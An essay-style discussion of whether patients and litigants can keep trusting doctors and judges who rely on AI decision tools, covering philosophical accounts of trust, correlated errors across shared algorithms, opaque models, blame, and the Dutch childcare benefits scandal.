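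Alfano also asks whether the person at the start of the chain would keep trusting the third party if she got to know it herself. Suppose you tell a friend your secrets and discover that he passes them on to a sister you distrust. You would probably stop confiding in him. An employer may likewise lose faith in an employee who subcontracts part of a job to someone she considers unreliable. In both cases the extra link damages the original relationship, even though the friend and the employee may sincerely trust the people they chose. So whether trust survives an extra intermediary depends on who or what the intermediary is, and on what the person at the start of the chain would accept.

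Alfano also gives a reason for extending trust along a chain. People who are good at something tend to be better than average at judging who else is good at it, as pianists are with other pianists and doctors with doctors. This only partly supports the intermediary view. A radiologist can judge whether the program's reading of one scan is plausible, because she can read the scan. But she cannot work out from years of reading scans how often the program misses small cancers in women under fifty, because that is a statistical question.

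*Why isn't trust transitive?* describes a related danger in computer security, where an intermediary can add to the things another person has to trust without her consent, and sometimes without her knowledge. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an impossible world*, calls this corrosive because it prevents people from controlling, or even knowing about, the risks they run. In computer security, "trust" means something close to relying on what you cannot check, and the less of it users need, the better. Patients don't want to trust their doctors as little as possible, but they may well want to know what they are depending on.

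In Riverside County, which is testing the same tool, CalMatters reports that court attorneys use it mainly to draft research memos that help judges reach decisions. A litigant there could depend on a long chain of intermediaries: a judge who relies on an attorney, who relies on software built on other companies' models. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when AI wrote an entire document, and neither court would say whether plaintiffs know about the testing.

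Defenders of the intermediary view have a good answer, because their view doesn't require trust to be transitive. The woman with the mammogram doesn't need to trust the program, just as she doesn't need to trust the centrifuge that spins her blood sample. She trusts the radiologist, who vouches for the result. For Alfano, vouching for someone means making yourself accountable if they fail. If the radiologist accepts blame for a wrong report whether the mistake was her own or the program's, then the woman's trust stops at the radiologist, and the rest of the chain involves only reliance.

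The answer puts a heavy burden on the radiologist, who can't responsibly vouch for something she has no way to judge. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) makes this point about medical AI in general. Doctors must decide whether to trust a program's output, and patients must decide whether to trust their doctors' reliance on it. If the program gives no intelligible reasons, both have less basis for deciding.

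### What a judge can ask of a clerk

A judge can ask her clerk why a memo leaves out a case. The clerk may say she thought it irrelevant or admit she never found it, and either answer helps the judge decide how far to rely on the rest of the memo. Unlike a risk score, an LLM assistant can also answer such questions. But its answer is newly generated text, and may be a plausible justification that has little to do with how it produced the draft. Learned Hand's drafts link to their sources, which helps a judge check what a draft asserts but not notice what it omits.

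Clerks also know that a judge can dismiss them. Courts can cancel a software company's contract, and the company has a reputation to protect. Hatherley points out that Northpointe, the maker of the risk-scoring tool COMPAS, faced lawsuits and serious damage to its reputation over allegations of racial bias. Such risks give a company a reason to make its product good overall. They give less protection in a single case, because the company may never hear about a bad draft that a judge corrected, whereas a clerk will hear about theirs.

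The largest difference between a clerk and software is that the clerk has duties. A clerk who wrote a memo without reading the filings would wrong the judge and the parties, but software can't wrong anyone in this sense. Hatherley observes that if an AI system misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, it would be misguided to blame the system, and people would look to the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Nickel would agree, and would say that these people's duties are enough. But the developers have never seen the case, so they can only promise that the tool works well in general. If the judge only skims the file, a clerk who drafts the ruling should still have read all of it, but if software drafts the ruling, perhaps nobody with a duty to the court has.

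A thermometer also can't answer questions, fear for its job or owe a duty, but patients don't mind because the doctor knows what it measures and can check it against another one. Diagnostic programs and drafting tools do work that specialists and clerks used to do, but can't take on their obligations. A defender who compares these tools to thermometers when discussing duty, and to clerks when discussing skilled judgment, is being inconsistent.

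### Choosing and weighing the output

Even before automation, decision-makers did not always choose their sources. A hospital usually picks both the laboratory and the software its doctors use. In Los Angeles, ethical rules keep judges out of contract negotiations. Samantha Jessner, the judge who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, told CalMatters that until recently she had not known the tool might spread beyond civil cases. Patients and litigants therefore have to trust the institution to choose well, as patients already do when a hospital hires a radiologist. They can still trust the individual decision-maker to weigh what the source supplies.

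She doesn't need to know how the software works to do that. Few doctors could explain the chemistry of every blood test they order, but they have some idea how often a test gives misleading results and in which patients. Hatherley lists ways to give them similar knowledge about software. Developers can publish model cards, which describe a system's strengths and limitations, and hospitals can test a program on their own patients before doctors see its output. He thinks such measures could already reduce many of the risks if hospitals, regulators and others spent the time and money.

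Learned Hand's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, goes further and argues that software is easier to assess than people. He told CalMatters that he doesn't claim his machine is free of bias, only that people can test it. He has a point, since a court could run a thousand old motions through the tool and could hardly do that with a clerk. But when CalMatters published its report in May 2026, the company had not yet released the results of its own bias and accuracy tests. Without those results, a judge has less basis for deciding how much to rely on a draft.

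Nickel adds that software may have functions its users don't know about. A hospital's managers might use the same program to compare doctors' performance or costs. A doctor who knew this might follow the score for reasons unrelated to the patient, and one who didn't would misjudge what the software was for.

### Two doctors and one program

People who doubt a decision about them can sometimes appeal or get a second opinion. This is useful because two people often make different mistakes. Suppose two doctors each misdiagnose 10% of patients and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doctor about a patient does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Out of 1,000 patients, the first doctor will be wrong about 100, and the second will also be wrong about only 10 of those. The other 90 can see that the doctors disagree and that somebody should look again.

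If both doctors instead adopt the output of one program that is also wrong about 10% of patients, each is as accurate as before, but they are wrong about the same 100 people. Because the doctors never disagree, a second opinion doesn't catch any of these errors.

| Arrangement | Patients each doctor gets wrong, per 1,000 | Patients both get wrong, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent doctors, each wrong in 10% of cases | 100 | 10 |
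| Both adopt a program that is wrong in 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Both adopt a better program that is wrong in 4% | 40 | 40 |
| Both check the 10% program, and each independently catches half its errors without adding any | 50 | 25 |

The better program helps a patient who sees only one doctor, since her risk of a wrong diagnosis falls from 10% to 4%. A patient who would have consulted two doctors may be worse off, because the chance that both are wrong rises from 1% to 4%.

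Real doctors' errors aren't independent, since a scan that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If each errs with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both err is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.3, that chance is 3.7%. The shared program raises it to 10%, which is a smaller loss of protection than in the simple example but still a large one.

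Computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) warns that when errors correlate, trying elsewhere protects people far less than they would expect, and the same people can be harmed repeatedly. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) extends this concern to courts, where even an algorithm more accurate than its rivals might lead many courts to miss the same kind of extenuating circumstance. The problem could also affect appeals. The Michigan Supreme Court already uses Learned Hand to review applications for permission to appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the trial judge had used the same tool, a fact missing from the trial judge's summary might also be missing from the Supreme Court's.

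Defenders of the intermediary view reply that textbooks and guidelines also spread errors. They are right that shared error is not unique to machines. Two doctors who learned the same mistaken rule will both apply it, and guidelines exist partly to make doctors act alike. But doctors who share a textbook still examine the patient separately, so one may notice something the other missed. A diagnostic program can spread mistakes about individual patients as well as mistaken rules.

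In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) offer a more general defence. They mostly discuss hiring, where they argue that a shared algorithm need not exclude more people. If there are ninety jobs and a hundred candidates, ten candidates will go without a job however the firms choose. That reasoning doesn't apply to diagnosis, because the number of correct diagnoses isn't fixed, but two of their other points do. They argue that discrimination is easier to detect and remove in a single algorithm than in a complex mixture of many. They also accept that several equally good algorithms contain more information than one, but suggest combining them into a single tool that performs at least as well. They are unsure whether this is feasible.

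Using models from three companies, as Learned Hand does, may give only limited protection against shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models agreed more with one another than with the correct answers, especially when the models were large or came from the same company.

The last row of the table shows a more familiar safeguard. If both doctors check the program properly, they are both wrong about 25 patients in 1,000 instead of 100, even though the program is no better. The harm a shared error does depends on how often the program's users catch it.

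### What it means to keep the final judgment

On the intermediary view, the decision-maker keeps the final judgment. This may mean only that nothing takes effect until she approves it, which is true of all decision support, and the Los Angeles court's review requirement reinforces it. It may also mean that she considers the case herself and would depart from the machine's output if the evidence called for it. Only this second meaning supports the conclusion that trust stays intact. A judge who signed every draft without reading it would keep her authority, but a litigant who had trusted her to consider his arguments would have good reason to feel betrayed.

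A rule can require judges to review drafts, but it can't guarantee that they do so with an open mind. The court's testing may not reveal whether they do. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract also allows testing on live cases. Tests on decided motions can show whether the drafts are accurate, but not how far a draft would have swayed the judge, because she ruled before seeing it. To find that out, researchers would have to give some decision-makers a machine's advice and others none, make some of the advice wrong, and compare what they decide. Only this kind of evidence can settle premise 3, which is a claim about how doctors and judges behave.

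## The view that the machine takes over the decision-maker's authority

If a machine is right more often than the doctor or judge who uses it, her corrections will tend to do more harm than good, so she has a reason to stop making them. On the displacement view, the machine then holds the authority that was the basis of the affected person's trust in her. She still signs the report or ruling but no longer makes the judgment behind it.

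Philosophers call this kind of authority epistemic. A source has epistemic authority on a question if others have good reason to believe an answer because that source gave it. A judge also has the legal authority to detain or release people, which software can't acquire by being accurate.

### Hatherley's argument

Hatherley gave the best-known version of the displacement view in the same 2020 paper in which he allowed that software used like a stethoscope would change little. His argument has five steps:

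1. People can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.
2. AI is likely to outperform doctors at central medical tasks.
3. Doctors ought to defer to a source that is more accurate than they are, so authority on medical questions will pass to the machine.
4. Patients will then rely on the machine where they used to trust a doctor.
5. So trusting relationships in medicine will become rarer or shallower.

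Hatherley supports the first step with two arguments, one about motives and one about obligation. The political theorist Russell Hardin held that trusting someone includes believing that she takes your interests into account because they are yours. He said he would not trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one built to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. Baier's requirement of goodwill also excludes machines. On obligation, Hatherley says that when a patient trusts a doctor to do something, the doctor normally acquires a duty to do it, and that a machine can't have duties. He compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise.

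Hatherley's second step was a forecast about diagnosis, prognosis and the choice of treatment, three of the four tasks that the physician Eric Cassell considered fundamental to medicine. (The fourth is finding causes, which is harder for systems that learn from correlations.) The evidence was thin at the time. He cites a review that found that AI did as well as clinicians on some diagnostic tasks, but only 14 of the 31,587 articles its search returned had compared the two on the same data. AI has improved greatly since then, which makes the forecast easier to defend.

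In support of the third step, Hatherley quotes the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. They argue that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate and reliable source should treat it as an expert and align her verdicts with it. Hatherley adds a practical problem for the intermediary view, which is that hospitals want medical AI largely because doctors make mistakes. AI can prevent those mistakes only if doctors sometimes give its output more weight than their own judgment, so a hospital can't promise fewer errors while also promising that doctors' judgment will count as much as before.

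Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, question whether accuracy is enough for authority. They start from an account that bases doctors' authority on the scientific method behind medical practice, and argue that medical AI uses a different method. If they are right, a very accurate program might be worth relying on without having a doctor's authority.

The fourth step is the weakest. Patients trust doctors for honesty, attention and the sensible use of discretion as well as for correct answers. A program that diagnoses better than a doctor doesn't take over the doctor's duty to tell the patient the truth about the diagnosis. A patient who has never heard of the program also can't transfer trust to it, and goes on trusting the doctor, perhaps for a judgment the doctor no longer makes. The argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about what patients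 are warranted in trusting doctors for than as a prediction that they will trust doctors less. Hatherley notes that patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment. Those benefits would last as long as patients kept trusting their doctors, even if that trust were no longer warranted.

### Three objections from Mainz

The philosopher Jakob Thrane Mainz replied to Hatherley in the same journal with *Medical AI* (2023). He first objects that at least one account of trust allows machines to be trustworthy. Mark Coeckelbergh counts an artificial agent as trustworthy if people believe it will do what it is supposed and expected to do. This objection applies to step 1, but it may change only the meaning of "trustworthy". Mainz takes no position on whether Coeckelbergh's account reduces trust to reliability. If it does, Hatherley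 can accept that machines are trustworthy in that sense and repeat his argument about the kind of trust that someone can betray.

Mainz's second objection, "so what", is that people mostly care whether the program is accurate and consistent. He compares complaining that it isn't trustworthy to complaining that a beloved vintage sports car doesn't love you back. The objection challenges the importance of step 5 by suggesting that patients lose little if they exchange some trust for accuracy. Mainz presents it as an attack on step 1, but it would still work if step 1 were true. He also accepts step 3, since he thinks practitioners must follow an algorithm that consistently performs better than they do, all things considered. He therefore agrees that authority moves to the machine but denies that this is a serious loss.

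For a throat infection, he is probably right. His reply is less convincing where nobody can check how a decision-maker handled a particular case, because a program's average accuracy doesn't protect a patient whose doctor carelessly gave it the wrong scan. It is weaker still in court, given Tyler's evidence that people care about how a judge reaches a decision as well as the outcome.

The third objection is that trust does not by itself create moral obligations. Mainz imagines a doctor and a patient who are both Jehovah's Witnesses. The patient will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. He refuses it, and trusts the doctor not to tell his wife, an atheist, that a transfusion was an option. The doctor keeps quiet and the patient dies. Mainz finds it implausible that the patient's trust morally obliged the doctor to keep quiet, whatever the law on confidentiality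 may require.

Some readers will think the doctor did have such a duty, but they would probably attribute it to his role, which supports Mainz's general point. But the objection damages only one of Hatherley's two grounds for step 1, and Hatherley can repair that ground with Hawley's account. On that account, doctors' obligations come from the commitments they take on, whether or not anyone trusts them to meet those commitments, and software can't take on commitments either. So none of the three objections defeats step 1, though Hatherley most needs to answer the second.

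### When the doctor and the machine disagree

Suppose a doctor and a program each answer the same yes-or-no question for 1,000 patients. The doctor is right for 85% of them and the program for 90%, their errors are independent, and the program gives no reasons. They will agree on 780 patients and disagree on 220. When they disagree, the program is right 135 times and the doctor 85 times.

If the doctor always overrides the program, 50 more patients get a wrong answer than if she always follows it. But if she always follows it, her own reading makes no difference to anyone, and she only passes on the program's answers. To do better than the program, she would have to pick the right side in more than 135 of the 220 disagreements, or about 61%. She might manage this if she knew which kinds of patients the program tends to get wrong.

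The accounts of trust differ on what the doctor should do. On Baier's account, a doctor with goodwill cares more about the patient getting the right diagnosis than about making it herself. She should therefore follow the program unless she has reason to think it has gone wrong. Overriding it out of pride would be a failure of goodwill. But Baier also expects people with discretion not to mislead us about how they used it, so the doctor should not present the program's conclusion as her own.

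On Hawley's account, what the doctor should do depends on what she has committed herself to. If she undertook to provide the best diagnosis available, she breaks that commitment by overriding the program without a good reason. If the patient came for her own opinion, she breaks her commitment by passing on the program's diagnosis instead, even when the program is right. She can avoid the problem by telling the patient beforehand what she intends to do.

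O'Neill would ask what evidence the patient has about the source of the judgment. The doctor's reputation is poor evidence for a conclusion she only passed on, so the patient needs to know that the conclusion came from a program and how well that program has performed. If trust is just low-risk reliance, as a minority hold, the doctor should follow the program and the patient loses nothing. None of these accounts rules out a doctor passing on a program's conclusion, but Baier, Hawley and O'Neill give reasons against doing so secretly.

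The doctor also has a third choice. The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that whenever a diagnostic system contradicts the doctor in charge, another doctor should give a second opinion. If the second doctor is also right 85% of the time, independently of both the first doctor and the program, this does better than either simple policy:

| What happens when doctor and program disagree | Correct answers per 1,000 patients |
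|---|---|
| The doctor always overrides the program | 850 |
| The doctor always follows the program | 900 |
| A second doctor decides between them | 952 |

The gain would be smaller in a real hospital, where errors are rarely independent, and the hospital would have to pay for 220 extra opinions. Even so, a doctor can sometimes avoid the dilemma.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, argue that real disagreements are rarely this simple. In their example, a program that performs about as well as doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. Dr Parker prefers to give no drugs and watch the patient closely, partly because the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding after earlier bad experiences. Clinical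 guidelines don't settle which option is right. There may be no time for a second opinion, and a second doctor might suggest yet another treatment.

In this case, the program can compare the patient with many similar ones, while Dr Parker knows what the patient has told her. She might let the program partly change her mind and prescribe a short course of blood thinners, without either deferring to it or overriding it. Pozzi and colleagues object to the idea that one side must have authority, at least in the philosopher Arnon Keren's strong sense, in which an authority's word gives us a reason to disregard other evidence. Their objection applies to Hatherley's third step. A program's better record is a reason to give its output a lot of weight, but a doctor should stop considering other evidence only if she has nothing to add, which was true in the yes-or-no example but isn't true of Dr Parker.

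Pozzi and colleagues also think that claims that AI outperforms doctors are often exaggerated. That objection will weaken as programs improve, but the one about the doctor's extra information will hold as long as patients tell doctors things that programs don't take into account.

Many people in medicine oppose deferring to a machine, even an accurate one. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the doctor's judgment should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, found that most authors expect doctors to keep their epistemic authority. These are opinions about what should or will happen, and a student who holds them may still defer to a program that reports high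 confidence at the end of a long shift.

### Accurate programs that give no reasons

Some of the difficulty is that many medical AI systems are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can follow how they turn a scan into a diagnosis. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who use them give worse care, even if the results are reliable, because they can't explain their decisions to patients. He would allow black boxes only for patients in desperate situations, or to make suggestions that doctors can confirm for themselves, as a spellchecker does.

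Chan considers an objection from the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors prescribe lithium although nobody can explain why it works. The comparison fits treatments better than diagnoses. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can still explain why she thinks the patient has the illness it treats, but she couldn't explain this if the diagnosis came from an opaque system.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor can justifiably believe a program's results without seeing inside it. On their view, called computational reliabilism, she is justified if the results come from a process that is trustworthy most of the time. For example, staff can have good reason to believe that a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program is right without knowing how the program arrived at it.

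Users of a medical program need evidence that its process is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma describe four kinds. Developers can compare the program's output with known solutions and experimental data, and they can check that its results don't depend on a quirk of the model. Users can look at how it has performed in the past, and experts can assess it. Such evidence may not transfer from one hospital to another. Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between the New York hospital whose specialists had trained it and a hospital in Copenhagen.

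Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations solve the problem. A second program may draw a heat map over the parts of a scan that supposedly mattered to the first. But the second program is opaque too, so the doctor needs a reason to believe the map. Durán and Jongsma accept that such tools can add to the evidence that a program is reliable, but not replace it.

Medical AI has also become better at explaining its advice. BMJ's *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* (2025) describes AMIE, a medical system from Google that displays its reasoning step by step and cites clinical guidelines. When it advised on a suspected pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour of the adrenal gland, it cited a specific British guideline. A doctor can check whether the guideline supports the advice but, as with heat maps, she can't tell as easily whether the displayed steps produced the advice.

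A different worry is that nobody in the consulting room can judge whether the program is reliable. Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, call this a "reliability gap". They apply Durán and Jongsma's tests of reliability to several uses of AI, leaving out expert assessment because it concerns people and not the program. One program highlights areas of skin that may be melanoma. A doctor can check each area herself, and Buhr and colleagues think using such a program may even increase a patient's trust in her. Another program predicts how a patient's Alzheimer's disease will progress, using criteria it derived from the data. The doctor can judge whether the forecast is plausible, but she must wait to find out whether it is right.

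In the Alzheimer's case, the patient has to trust the doctor that the program is reliable, and the doctor has to trust the institutions that tested and approved it. Buhr and colleagues fear that this overburdens the doctor. Patients trust her more because they can't assess the program, but she can't fully assess it either. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, the patient may lose faith in her over an error she couldn't have detected.

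The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Durán and Jongsma explain what would justify a doctor's belief, while Buhr and colleagues ask whether she has that justification. She may well have it if her hospital has tested the program on its own patients, even if the program is opaque. Similarly, she can be responsible for using an MRI scanner whose workings she doesn't fully understand. This justification is hardest to get for long-range forecasts, because the developers may have replaced the program by the time the outcomes are known.

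Even a fully reliable program would leave the doctor with decisions to make. Durán and Jongsma imagine one that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. To keep the babies safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never develop the infection. A doctor can be justified in believing the program's estimate without being justified in acting on it. This limits the displacement view, since even a machine with complete authority on the size of the risk could have no authority on how to respond.

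### Trust in medicine as trust in science

In *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Klincewicz expects a change in the kind of trust patients have. He argues that trust in science is trust in a source of facts. A member of the public has good grounds for trusting a scientist who honestly reports the results of reliable research, provided she has good reason to believe that the scientist is doing so. It doesn't matter whether the scientist likes or respects her.

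Trust in medicine also depends on how doctors behave toward patients. Klincewicz follows the bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes, who describes an implicit contract in which the public lets doctors cut bodies and administer poisons on condition that they seek and deserve its trust. Patients who believe that their doctor cared about their recovery can accept that nothing more could have been done. Klincewicz thinks that if AI supplies the diagnosis and advice and doctors play only a minor role, medicine will be left with only the kind of trust that people have in science.

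He considers this a bad exchange. In several sciences, researchers who repeated published studies often failed to get the same results, and the public's distrust spread to scientists whose work was sound. The same could happen in medicine if a widely used model proved unreliable, and patients would have less personal trust in their doctors to limit the damage. Among other remedies, he suggests giving patients the right to contest a medical decision and demand an adequate explanation.

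How much patients would lose depends on their current relationship with the doctor. The woman with the mammogram already trusts a radiologist she will never meet because she relies on the clinic's hiring and checking, so her trust is much like trust in a laboratory. A patient who has seen the same family doctor for twenty years has more to lose. Klincewicz's forecast also assumes that doctors largely leave the process, but with decision support they remain in it.

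Other writers say the machine adds a third party to the relationship. Buhr and colleagues report that several studies treat doctor, patient and AI as a triad, with differences in knowledge between each pair. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* instead puts the AI on the doctor's side, in a "doctor + AI – patient" structure, and argues that this undermines the single source of authority on which the doctor's duty to inform was based. The second structure fits decision support better, because a patient who never sees the output has no direct relationship with the program. A triad is also misleading if it suggests three parties who can trust one another. Hatherley's first step rules out the machine as such a party, and on Nickel's account the third party would be its developers.

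### Values inside the ranking

A program can also take over a decision-maker's authority, or a patient's, by settling questions of value that look like questions of fact. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, gives the example of Watson for Oncology, which sorted treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease. The ranking did not account for the possibility that a patient with terminal cancer might prefer a shorter life with less suffering.

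McDougall argues that the patient's own priorities should shape the ranking of treatments from the start. If the doctor only discusses the finished list with her, she is reacting to a ranking based on someone else's priorities. McDougall fears a return to paternalism, with "computer knows best" in place of "doctor knows best". She proposes "value-flexible" software, which would ask the patient what matters to her and rank the treatments accordingly.

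Durán and Jongsma answer that a program threatens patients' choices when it leaves them only one option, whether or not the program is opaque. It should therefore list several suitable treatments, and the program or the doctor should add the risks and side effects. That would help, but it doesn't fully answer McDougall, because Watson offered several treatments and she objected to their order.

A stronger reply is that unaided experts have hidden values too. An oncologist who favours aggressive treatment may never mention that this is a preference, and McDougall concedes that doctors often fail to adapt care to what patients want. So the machine's hidden values don't show that it has made things worse. Using a machine may make hidden values harder to escape, because a patient can leave an aggressive oncologist for a gentler one, but switching won't help if both work from the same ranking.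 It may also make them easier to find and correct, because a program's ranking rule is written down somewhere and an oncologist's usually isn't.

Bail scores also reflect value judgments. The burglary defendant's score of four combines missed court dates with new arrests, so a forgotten hearing and a new burglary are treated as the same kind of failure, although a judge might think a text message reminder would prevent the first. If she reads the four only as "risky", she accepts the designers' view of what counts as risk.

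### The group and the individual

Suppose 30 out of every 100 past defendants with a score of four missed a hearing or were arrested again. The man can point out that the other 70 did neither, and that the score doesn't show which group he belongs to. Patients could make the same complaint about any statistic, but they have less reason to, because the doctor uses the figures for their benefit and they can refuse the treatment. The man may lose his liberty for other people's benefit, because of what defendants who resembled him did.

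A puzzle in legal philosophy shows why this seems unfair. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. A spectator picked at random is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, and "more likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in a civil case. Yet most people think it would be wrong to make him pay damages on that basis alone, because none of the evidence is about him in particular.

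The usual reply is that judges generalise too. A judge who expects a man with a job and two children to come back for his trial is relying on her beliefs about other men with jobs and children. She draws on fewer cases than the software does, and probably remembers the dramatic ones best. The rodeo puzzle concerns a past event, for which there might have been a witness or a ticket stub. No such evidence can exist for a hearing two months away, so any forecast of whether the man will attend must rest partly on how other people have behaved. If that made a forecast unjust, the judge's hunches would be as unjust as the score.

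This reply refutes the claim that a judge without software would consider only the individual, but it doesn't show that a score can replace a hearing. The score uses a fixed list of facts, which may include that the man missed a court date last year. If his lawyer explains that he was in hospital that day, the judge can disregard the missed date, but the software will still count it unless its designers provided for such excuses. The judge may predict less accurately than the software over a thousand defendants and still be the only one of the two who can take the hospital stay into account. The man can reasonably trust her to do that, even if she starts from the score.

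## Whether the decision-maker can still answer for the decision

If the judge detains the burglary defendant despite his hospital stay, he can ask her why. Answerability means being able and obliged to give one's own reasons for a decision, to accept blame for it and to correct it. The obligation comes with the office, and a judge who uses software still has it. It is less certain that she can still meet it, and she may be able to do some of these three things but not others. For example, a minister can accept blame for a decision she never saw, and a clerk can often explain a mistake he has no power to correct.

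### Reasons of one's own

A radiologist who signs "probably benign" may be relying on what the patient's scan shows, for instance that the specks are round and haven't changed since her last scan. The radiologist may also be relying on the program because it is usually right about scans like this one. Durán and Jongsma explain how a good record can justify believing the program, but a patient who asks what the radiologist saw in her scan would find that record an unsatisfying answer.

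In *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues start from the old idea that people are responsible only for what they know about and control. They think opaque advice may weaken a doctor's claim to that knowledge and control. Two doctors who disagree can exchange arguments, and each can then explain to the patient what persuaded them. A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program gets no arguments from it, so she can tell the patient little beyond the result. An LLM assistant will provide arguments, but they may not be what produced its advice.

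Judges have a stricter duty to give reasons, because the losing side needs them to appeal. But they don't have to write every word themselves. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes the Canadian case of *Cojocaru*, in which a trial judge copied large parts of the plaintiffs' submissions almost word for word. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying doesn't automatically invalidate a judgment. Courts presume that a judge has done her job unless a reasonable person would conclude that she did not put her mind to the issues and decide them independently.

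Lee, a Canadian lawyer, thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. That seems hasty, because a judge who decides a case and then has software write it up, as Rodriguez sometimes does in Texas, has still made the decision. The test is harder to apply to a judge who reads a machine's draft, finds it persuasive and rewrites it in her own style. Nobody could find any copying, and she may sincerely hold every reason in it by the time she signs. Whether she decided independently depends on whether she would have noticed if the draft had been wrong, and readers can't tell that from her ruling.

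### Blame and the person nearest the machine

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, even though she had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission wrote that without human failures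 the accident would have been a minor incident, though it also recommended designing control rooms around the people who use them. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made things worse, but she objects to explaining the accident by those actions alone, because designers had left out the indicator and managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging.

A radiologist could end up in the same position. If she agrees with a program that misses a cancer, her signature is on the report, while the people who built the program, bought it and decided how many scans she must read in an hour are much harder for a patient to find. For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians in Belgium. Patients consistently held the physician responsible, and one said there had to be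 "a physician behind it". Physicians worried about being liable for a system they could neither modify nor audit.

The obvious reply to Elish is that professionals accept this knowingly. The radiologist chose a job in which signing a report means answering for it, and she already answers for reports that rest on other people's work. On Hawley's account, a commitment binds her even if she would rather not have it. Patients also benefit, because they can complain to one identifiable person instead of several companies that blame each other.

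But people can be answerable for a mistake without being at fault for it. A shopkeeper who sells a faulty kettle owes the customer a new one, though he didn't make it. Similarly, a radiologist can owe a patient an honest account, an apology and prompt treatment for an error she couldn't have caught, and her hospital or its insurer can owe compensation. The reply to Elish justifies those duties, but it doesn't justify treating the radiologist as careless. That would be fair if she never opened the images, but not if a software update had made the program worse at reading dense breasts and nobody had told her.

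To accept knowingly, the doctor would also need some idea of how often the program errs and a real chance to refuse to use it. A hospital that switches it on without notice gives her neither. Ammeling and colleagues suggest settling in advance what developers, hospitals and doctors each have to do. The public may still blame the doctor, but a court could at least check who had failed to do their part.

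### Correcting the mistake

Decision-makers can usually reverse their own decisions. A radiologist can issue a new report, and a judge can reconsider bail. Neither can fix the software, so unless someone reports the error to the developer, the next radiologist may get the same wrong category for a similar scan.

Someone also has to discover the mistake. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) concerns an arbitrator who relied on nonexistent legal references. The references were central to his reasoning, and the court annulled the award in April 2026. Invented references are easy to check, but it is much harder to find out that a machine singled somebody out for a bad reason, especially if the official handling the case doesn't know the reason either.

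### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of daycare for working parents. For years its tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud, stopped their benefit and demanded back past payments. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 people wrongly treated as deliberate fraudsters. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

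From April 2013 to November 2019, the authority's benefits office used a risk model to choose which new or changed claims its staff should check by hand. The model scored each claim from 0 to 1 by comparing it with past claims that officials had found correct or incorrect, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between the family's home and the daycare. Every month, officials received as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time to check and decided whether each one met the legal requirements. Formally, the model only supported decisions, and a human made every adverse one.

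The officials learned almost nothing about why a claim had reached them. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that they could not see which indicators lay behind a score. It quotes a written statement by the tax administration that the official handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. The state secretary for finance added in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), that the reviewers did not know the score either.

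The case is often used as an example of automation bias, but it is an odd one because officials couldn't defer to a number they had never seen, although they may have been suspicious of any claim sent to them for checking. Their difficulty was that they could answer only some of the questions a parent might ask. They could say that a document was missing, but not why they were checking this family and not the neighbours.

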